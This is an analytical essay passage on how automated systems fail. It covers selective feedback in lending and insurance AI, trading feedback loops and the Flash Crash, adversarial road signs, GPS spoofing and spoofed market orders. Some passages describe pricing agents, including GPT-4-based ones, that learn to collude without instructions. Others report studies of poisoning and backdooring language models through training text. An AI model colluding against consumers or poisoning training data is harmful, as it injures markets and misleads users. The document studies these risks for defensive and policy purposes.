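A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. It therefore finds out about a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, but never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. This is called selective feedback, because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes enter the data.

Suppose a lender approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90 per cent. Self-employed applicants would repay 95 per cent of the time, but the model estimates 85. The lender refuses them all, so it gets no repayment data on them and has no reason to revise the estimate. If the model instead estimates 95 per cent for a group whose true rate is 85, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the model. Over the years, the lender corrects the overestimates that lead to bad loans, but not the underestimates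 that lead it to refuse good applicants. The model's measured accuracy looks excellent because the lender can measure it only on the people it approved.

A lender can learn whether the applicants it refuses would repay by approving a few of them at random. If it lends to 400 self-employed applicants it would otherwise refuse and 380 repay, it can estimate the group's repayment rate at 95%, to within about 2 percentage points. The experiment costs the lender money through extra defaults, and a competitor that skips it avoids that cost.

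### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Health insurers also risk two kinds of mistake. Refusing treatment that a patient needs harms the patient, and paying for treatment that the patient doesn't need wastes the insurer's money. Suppose the first mistake does $20,000 worth of harm and the second wastes $5,000. An insurer that counts both losses should refuse only when the treatment is more than 80 per cent likely to be unnecessary (20 / 25). If the insurer counts only its own losses, and a wrongful refusal costs it $500 in appeals, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent (0.5 / 5.5).

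This incentive explains much of the suspicion about nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of further care the patient should need. Families of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The suit could cover thousands of people in 21 states, as Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

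The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter traces the often-repeated "90% error rate" to the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed and that about 90 per cent of the denials they appealed were reversed.

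The error rate can't be estimated well from those two numbers, because of selective feedback. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 denials, so the share that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. It is probably below 90 per cent, since people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, but some of the frailest patients may have had a strong case and nobody to argue it.

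Figures for all of Medicare Advantage narrow the range a little. Potter writes that private plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. So the plans or their reviewers overturned roughly one denial in ten, counting denials made with and without AI. Some patients may have won their appeals by sending in missing paperwork.

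UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. It calls the tool a guide to the care a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That distinction matters less if staff had to keep to the tool's projections. According to internal documents reported by the health news site STAT, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected (about five hours on a 20-day stay), and employees who missed it risked discipline.

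A target like that would be harmful even if each projection were the exact average for similar patients. Suppose those patients need 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Half of them need more than 20 days, and one in six needs more than 26. Staff could meet the target on average by balancing long stays against short ones, but if they applied it to each patient, they would end care too early for half of them. The lengths of past stays in the database are also only a proxy for the care patients needed, since some patients went home because their insurance stopped paying.

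In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm, according to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). As of late September no court had decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

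### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. But in January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

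Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. Either way, the contractor that processes Medicare's claims follows the company's decision, as Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), explains. The software can approve a request by itself, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Clinicians would be a weak safeguard if they mostly accepted what the software recommends. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and can appeal if Medicare then refuses to pay.

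The WISeR companies earn a share of the spending they avert, whereas the contractors that usually review Medicare's claims receive only the cost of reviewing them. In terms of the threshold rule, a WISeR company gains from each refusal that stands and bears none of the harm when the refusal is wrong. If the patient wins on appeal, the company loses its payment for that case, which leaves it no worse off than if it had approved the request.

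Medicare also lowers the pay of companies that score badly for speed and accuracy. Contract documents show that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the records. If a company refused enough extra requests to raise its savings by 30 per cent, a 10 per cent cut would still leave it 17 per cent better off (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). The contracts also give officials a stronger tool. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that officials sent warnings to four of the six companies in the first three months and threatened to withhold one company's payments.

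EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in those three months, and one of the two refused more than it approved. According to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, an association of sleep doctors, reviewers in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review, compared with 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage nationally. One would expect a lower rate for treatments that officials chose because doctors overuse them. The incentive doesn't explain every failure either. The Ohio company's software was unfinished at the launch, so the company planned to approve every request automatically, at no profit to itself. A radiologist in Oklahoma told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the operation because of numbness.

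The first study of the pilot's effects, by Neprash and Barnett, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that spinal injections fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states and the other targeted treatments by about 20 per cent. Use of treatments that officials had planned to include but left out hardly changed, which is good evidence that the pilot caused the drop. The data also include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger. The measured effect faded between the first and second quarters.

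But the number of treatments avoided is only a proxy for waste avoided. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients needed the care they went without. A company that refused requests at random would also have reduced the number of treatments. Delay has the same effect, because a patient who gives up while waiting is counted as a saving. Medicare promises an answer within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days.

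Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted in July against ending the pilot. The law that currently funds the pilot expires on 11 December, and a House committee has already approved a ban on funding it.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a better target, but it is hard to find one that doesn't share the old one's fault. A count of chronic illnesses is better than cost, but it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, so it still underestimates how ill people are if they rarely see one. Developers can at least compare candidate targets without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method that identified the biased target in the care-management data from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the total.

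Developers can also leave out inputs. More information normally improves a prediction, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that it can make decisions worse when the target is a proxy. If an input is related to the proxy and the real quantity in opposite directions, with the other inputs held equal, the model does better without it. Distance from a hospital might be such an input, because people who live far away may be slightly sicker yet have lower medical costs. Developers need some data on the real quantity to apply this test, but they usually rely on a proxy because they have little of that data.

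Regulators can correct a threshold by making the operator pay for both kinds of mistake. The fewer mistakes come to light, the larger the penalty has to be. If only 1 wrongful denial in 500 reaches an appeal, the fine would have to be 500 times the harm to have its full effect, and no regulator is likely to impose that. A more practical approach is for independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 100 errors in 1,000 refusals, the true rate would be between about 8 and 12 per cent, a far better estimate than any number of appeals can provide. The reviewers would still depend on the medical records, and they should not know the first decision.

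Outsiders can do little of this without knowing what a system predicts or where its threshold lies. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more transparency about how AI tools approve and deny claims. But publishing the criteria also shows doctors which words in a record lead to an approval. Some will use those words to describe their patients more carefully, and others to get unnecessary treatment paid for. The score then becomes a worse measure of need than it was when the developers tested it.

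## Many automated systems acting at once

A system with accurate data, the right target and a sensible threshold can still do harm when many others act the same way at the same time. An investor who sells shares as the price drops limits a loss, but if a thousand do so together, they push the price down further, and most of them get less than they expected.

Something similar can happen on the road. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them first asked remote staff for confirmation, a sensible precaution for one car at one junction. Waymo said afterwards that these requests spiked, answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At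 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, and a car that joins it after ten minutes will wait a quarter of an hour, a delay that tests of a single car would not reveal.

### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose that every 1 per cent fall in a share price triggers automated sales that lower the price by a further g per cent. An initial fall of d per cent then causes a second fall of g × d, which causes a third of g² × d, and so on. If g is below 1, the total fall is

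d × (1 + g + g² + …) = d / (1 − g).

(The sum ignores that each percentage applies to a lower price than the last, which matters little when the falls are small.) If g is 0.5, the total is double the initial fall, so a 2 per cent drop becomes 4 per cent. If g is 0.9, the total is ten times the initial fall, so the same drop becomes 20 per cent. If g is 1, each round of sales lowers the price as much as the round before, so the sum has no limit and the price keeps falling until something outside the model stops it, such as bargain hunters, a trading halt or sellers running out of shares. If g is above 1, each round lowers the price by more than the last.

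The value of g is the sum of the contributions from all the firms in the market. If ten firms' programs each contribute 0.09, g is 0.9. One such program alone would turn a 2 per cent fall into about 2.2 per cent, so a firm that tested only its own program would find almost nothing wrong. But if an eleventh firm started using the same program, g would rise to 0.99 and the multiplier would rise from 10 to 100.

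The speed of trading determines whether anyone has time to step in. When g is 0.9, the price completes 90 per cent of its fall after 22 rounds of selling. That takes about a month of trading if investors react once a day, which gives buyers plenty of time to notice that the shares have become cheap, but only 22 seconds if programs react once a second.

### When firms share a model

Sales by different firms reinforce each other only if the firms sell at the same time. Suppose 20 firms each have a program that sells by mistake on 5 per cent of days. If their mistakes are independent, an average of one firm a day sells by mistake, and ten or more do so on the same day about once in 90 million days. If all 20 firms license the same model and feed it the same data, the average is still one firm a day, but all 20 sell by mistake together on one day in 20. A supervisor who inspected each firm separately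 would find the same 5 per cent error rate in both cases.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern in November 2026 about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also warned that AI agents could move deposits out of a troubled bank faster than the bank can respond. Having an agent move money at the first sign of trouble is prudent for one saver, but a bank can't repay every saver at once because it has lent out most of the money.

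Firms can behave alike without sharing a supplier. Models trained separately on the same twenty years of prices may learn the same patterns, and firms with similar risk limits may all have to sell when prices become more volatile. Each firm has good reasons to choose the best model and a cautious limit, and its competitors have much the same reasons.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In the two best-known failures of automated trading, the programs followed fixed rules that people had written and did not use modern AI. Both failures are still relevant because the damage came from the programs' speed and their effects on one another, and replacing the rules with a learned model would not remove either cause.

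On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down about 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

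The pension fund's broker in the earlier example used the same kind of rule. The rule works well as long as heavy trading means many willing buyers. That afternoon, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund company's program counted all this trading as volume and sold faster.

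Buy orders in the futures market shrank from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million by 2:45. The exchange's safeguards then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the rest as the price rose.

Many individual shares also lost their buyers. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. So many firms paused at once that some shares had almost no genuine bids left. Some then sold for a cent, because the only remaining bids were placeholders that dealers had posted to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Exchanges and regulators cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels moments earlier. In the model, a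 buyer who steps back raises g for everyone else, so a reasonable precaution by one firm can make the whole market more fragile.

Blame for the crash is still disputed. Prosecutors later charged a London trader whose false orders, they said, had contributed to it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders' programs did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, though the same pattern had been harmless on other days.

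Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's 2013 order against it. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To prepare for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, engineers wrote code that reused a signal. The signal had once switched on a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

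When the market opened, orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function should have stopped once each customer's order was complete. But in 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted completed shares, and they had not retested the function since, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

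To fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and the old function started there as well. Running identical copies normally protects a firm if one machine fails, but here it let a mistaken repair spread the fault to all of them. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a short search for the cause was expensive. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

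The fault also affected the data that other firms' programs received. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. A program that treated those price moves as a response to news about the companies would have been wrong, even though it was working correctly.

### Programs that learn to collude

Knight's engineers could trace every mistaken order to a line of code. Tracing mistakes is harder with programs that learn from results, because together they may settle into behaviour that nobody programmed or intended. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by having such programs set prices in a simulated market.

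In the basic version, two firms sold similar products and chose one of 15 prices in each round. Each firm's program could use the two prices from the previous round and its own profit, but had no information about demand and no way to communicate with the other. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each choice is likely to bring in the long run in each situation. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible choices, so the table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the program moved one entry part of the way towards

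profit in this round + 0.95 × the best estimate for the next situation.

At first the programs chose prices mostly at random. As time went on, they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms would have charged about 1.47, and a cartel about 1.92. With two firms, the programs typically earned profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. This share fell with more firms, but in the study's main setting it was still 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

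High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices rose again. Human cartels discourage price cuts in a similar way, by making sure that a member who cuts prices loses more money later than it gains at first.

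This learning took 850,000 rounds on average. That is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about ten days at one a second, though demand and competitors would have to stay the same throughout. The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* that prices came out much closer to the competitive level when programs also learned from what they would have earned at other prices.

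Newer systems weaken the objection about time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave the pricing task to agents built on GPT-4, which reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds without being told to collude. There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that where two or three German petrol stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it.

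Traders can collude by holding back their orders. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 shares and makes about $11,100. If each holds back and buys 2,500, each makes $12,500. One of them could cheat by buying 3,750 and make about $14,100 that day. But if the other then competes for two days or more, the cheat loses more than the roughly $1,600 gained. Collusion also hurts other investors, who learn less from the price about what the share is worth, because it rises by only $5 of the $10 gap, compared with $6.67 under competition.

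*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several Q-learning programs with private information about an asset's value traded alongside investors who bought and sold at random. Each program was designed to maximize only its own profit and could not communicate with the others, yet together they earned more than competing traders would.

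They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously until the price moved further than expected, a sign that another program had traded aggressively, and then to trade aggressively in response. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not tell enough about each other's trades from prices for such threats to work. They still became cautious, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive order makes $15 or loses $5 with equal probability, an average gain of $5, while a cautious order always makes $4. A program that gives up on aggressive orders once their average result drops below $4 has a 50% chance of giving up after its first attempt, and it then never learns that aggressive orders make more on average. The lender that refuses good applicants makes the same error, but the trading programs profit from it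 if they all make it.

Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between firms. In the first case, there is at least a threat, which investigators might detect by testing the programs. In the second, each program has merely learned badly, so a regulator would struggle to say what the firm did wrong.

Critics object that these markets are far simpler than real ones. They contain one asset and a few programs of the same type, and conditions stay stable for a very long time. In a real market, high profits attract newcomers. In the example above, a third informed trader could make $6,250 by buying 2,500 shares while the other two held back. The objection is a strong reason to doubt any estimate of how common such collusion is, but a weaker reason to doubt that collusion can arise without instructions, particularly in markets where few traders have the relevant information and newcomers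 would buy the same software.

### The Bank of England's case

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued against AI traders in a May 2024 speech. He feared that programs trading on estimates of value would make the market more brittle and highly correlated, and that programs analysing the flow of orders could learn to amplify shocks (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). He wanted firms to test such programs extensively against each other before using them (Kitco, 2024). Hall was describing possible harms, and in October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

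In her June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

Better evidence that similar strategies amplify price moves comes from hedge funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that many of them borrow heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When one of these funds loses money, it may have to sell bonds to reduce its debts, which lowers prices further and puts pressure on the other funds. Market intelligence suggests that such sales contributed to the recent rise in French bond yields, which means that the bonds' prices fell. The effects on other markets were limited, and Britain's government bond market functioned well.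 The feedback model describes this case, with g well below 1, but the report does not attribute the sales to AI.

The report also mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It links these incidents mainly to cyber attacks and operational failures, so they are a reason to doubt that firms could keep trading agents under control, but not evidence of how such agents would affect prices. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also considered what might happen to markets if many agents responded to similar information or interacted across institutions.

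Simulations could help central banks learn how AI agents behave when many trade at once. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI, a description Breeden (2026) rejects in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project aims to let central banks observe and analyse how such agents behave, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Breeden wants to find out which features of the agents' design lead to herding.

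Such a simulation could estimate g directly. If researchers lower a price by 2 per cent and the agents' sales bring the total fall to 5 per cent, g is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The researchers could then give half the agents a different model, repeat the shock and measure how much g changes. The estimates would apply only to the simulated market, but comparing them might show which designs are more dangerous.

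The rest of the Bank's case is conjecture. Breeden says that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in the Bank of England speech *Principals and Agents*. He said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Simulations support the concern about collusion, and the Flash Crash shows that simpler programs can cause the other two problems.

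In addition to guardrails that could stop trading across the market, Breeden raises the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Such an objective would need a measurable proxy for stability, with all the problems that proxies have. A firm would also be at a disadvantage if its agent kept buying in a crash while competitors' agents sold, so regulators would probably have to impose the objective on every firm.

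### Why varied agents could steady markets

In the same model, automated traders could also make markets calmer. A program that buys when prices fall reduces g. If two of the ten firms in the earlier example bought as much as each of the others sold, g would be 8 × 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.54, and the multiplier would drop from 10 to about 2.2. If buyers outweighed sellers, g would be negative and the total fall would be smaller than the initial one. Fast, well-informed programs might be good at buying when prices fall, since they can spot a share that has become too cheap sooner than a person could.

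Automation has improved ordinary trading. The New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in stages in 2003, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. They found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies, and made quotes more informative. Investors benefit from this, but the result is an average over mostly calm days, and traders who offer good prices on those days can still withdraw in a crisis, as many did in 2010.

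Experiments also suggest that language models may herd less than people. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) gave finance professionals private hints about whether an asset's value was high or low, and let them see earlier trades. Some participants herded, meaning they followed the other traders against their own hint. When researchers repeated the experiment with language models, the models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than the professionals. The models could still herd when they were explicitly told to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

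The result is encouraging about one cause of herding, which is copying other people. It doesn't settle the Bank's main worry, because every participant in the experiment received a separate hint. If thousands of agents use the same model to interpret the same news, they can all sell together without copying each other. Giving them different instructions might prevent this, or they might need different models and data. Supervisors could test both possibilities in simulations, but to apply the results they would need to know which models and data each trading firm uses.

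## Manipulated sensor readings, records and market data

When many programs react to the same data, anyone who can falsify the data can influence all of them at once, sometimes just by putting up a road sign or placing a trading order.

Some manipulation exploits a weakness in the model, as when a change too small for people to notice makes it give a wrong answer. In other cases, the model responds as its developers intended, but to false data, such as a false position reading or a fake market order. Better training can make a model less sensitive to tiny changes, but it can't correct false data.

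### Why small changes can add up

Suppose a simple classifier calculates its score from the brightness of an image's 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If the brightness of each pixel changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to see, each change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

If the changes are random, about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out, typically leaving a net change of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If every change raises the score, they add up to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0, a hundred times as much.

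A score of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 38 per cent. Random noise leaves that probability unchanged, but the aligned changes raise it to 62 per cent and reverse the answer. Random changes would have to add up to 50 times their typical total to have the same effect. This practically never happens, so a developer could test the classifier with random noise for years without discovering the problem. The ratio of the aligned total to the typical random total is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 1,000 for a photograph with a million pixels.

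In the strict sense, an adversarial input is the altered version of an original input x that makes the model's error largest when no single value may change by more than ε. It is written x + δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Ordinary testing measures only the average error.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks' vulnerability to manipulated inputs is usually explained by their structure: many, though not linear overall, consist of pieces that are linear over short distances. They add that neither overfitting nor incomplete training causes the vulnerability, and that an input that fools one model often fools another. Early researchers instead attributed it to having too little data for problems with so many inputs, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.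 Collecting more data would be a remedy only if that shortage were the cause.

### Altered road signs

In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their model classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames, as they reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. *DARTS* (2018) described similar drive-by tests and also measured success by the share of frames that the model misclassified.

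Commercial systems have resisted such attacks much better. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods of hiding a sign from a model on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 that detect stop signs, speed limits or both. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so the researchers prepared the altered signs using academic models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and academic model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop sign detection, and the researchers told its manufacturer. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

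They suspect that memory explains much of the difference. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after detecting it for one second, and discarded it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance at each, it hides the sign only 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). A fake sign is easier to plant in such a car because it has to be detected only once. Even with an independent 10 per cent chance at each of the 20 moments, it would register at least once 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^20).

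But memory can't explain the results, because the only car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between academic and commercial models probably matter more. The low success rate applies only to hiding signs, since the researchers didn't test fake ones on the four cars. They also drove at 5 miles per hour, which gives a car far longer to detect a sign than it would have on an ordinary road.

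### Satellite navigation in aviation

Interference with satellite navigation is an everyday problem for airlines. A receiver calculates its position from weak radio signals sent by satellites. Jamming drowns out those signals so that the receiver cannot calculate a position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make it report a false one.

IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) contains figures from the aircraft of more than 300 operators. (IATA is the airlines' trade association.) The rate at which aircraft lost the GPS signal doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then levelled off:

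| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

These figures probably understate spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position and record no loss. IATA is still developing a separate measure of spoofing. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the association of air traffic control providers, counts thousands of interference events a day worldwide and dates the rapid rise to late 2023.

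One false position can cause several faults, because many systems on an aircraft use it. The terrain warning system compares the position with a map of the ground, so it may tell the crew to pull up over flat land or fail to warn them near a mountain. The aircraft also broadcasts its position to controllers and other aircraft, and its data link gets the time from the same satellites used to find the position. Some effects outlast the interference. Of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, about 10 per cent were still broadcasting positions with the lowest integrity rating when they reached the ocean, according to a presentation from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026).

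A medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). The jamming may not have caused the crash, since pilots can fly without GPS.

Regulators have mostly responded with procedures. In July the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), gave pilots and controllers standard phrases for reporting interference. In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) found that the Federal Aviation Administration had more to do to counter jamming and spoofing.

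### Poisoned medical text

Language models are vulnerable to data poisoning because they learn largely from text that developers gather from the internet, where anyone can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001 per cent of its tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation, and models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one experiment replaced a million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent.

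That is a modest increase, but it would be hard to detect. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate medical language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for models that received poisoned data in a later, specialised round of training. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and five are about vaccines, a model that gets all five wrong loses at most half a percentage point. Chance could easily produce a difference that large between two models.

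Training a language model on more text may not weaken the effect of poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. An attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every scale, so the percentage needed fell as the amount of training text grew.

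The research was on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the attacker chooses a rare trigger, no honest documents compete with the attacker's. False claims about vaccines, however, compete with many accurate ones, so the number of articles needed to spread them might well grow with the size of the collection.

### Fake orders and a false tweet

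Many trading programs compare how many shares or contracts people are offering to sell with how many they are offering to buy. If sell orders and buy orders each total 3,000 contracts, the market looks balanced. In a tactic that regulators also call spoofing, a trader adds sell orders for 2,000 contracts, intending to cancel them, and so raises the sellers' share to 62.5 per cent (5,000 / 8,000). Programs that predict a price fall from this imbalance will then sell, and the trader can buy at a lower price before cancelling.

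Navinder Singh Sarao, the London trader whom prosecutors charged after the Flash Crash, placed fake orders in S&P 500 futures on and off from 2010 to 2015. His main program placed 19,888 large sell orders, and other traders filled all or part of only 90, according to CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). While the program was running, the fake orders averaged about $129 million in value, and Sarao's genuine trades made at least 1.7 times as much per contract as they did when no fake orders were active. Sarao admitted the findings. Smaller cases continue. Banares (2025), in *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*, reported a $200,000 penalty for a trader and his firm over fake orders that allegedly outnumbered the genuine ones five to one.

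False news can mislead trading programs too. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1 per cent within minutes, temporarily erasing about $136 billion in market value, and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. People sold as well, but the speed of the fall suggests that programs scanning the news contributed.

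The programs in both cases could be misled without having the kind of flaw that adversarial inputs exploit. A large sell order usually means that somebody wants to sell, and a report from a major news agency is usually true. A careful human trader would have made the same inference, but more slowly.

### Who gains

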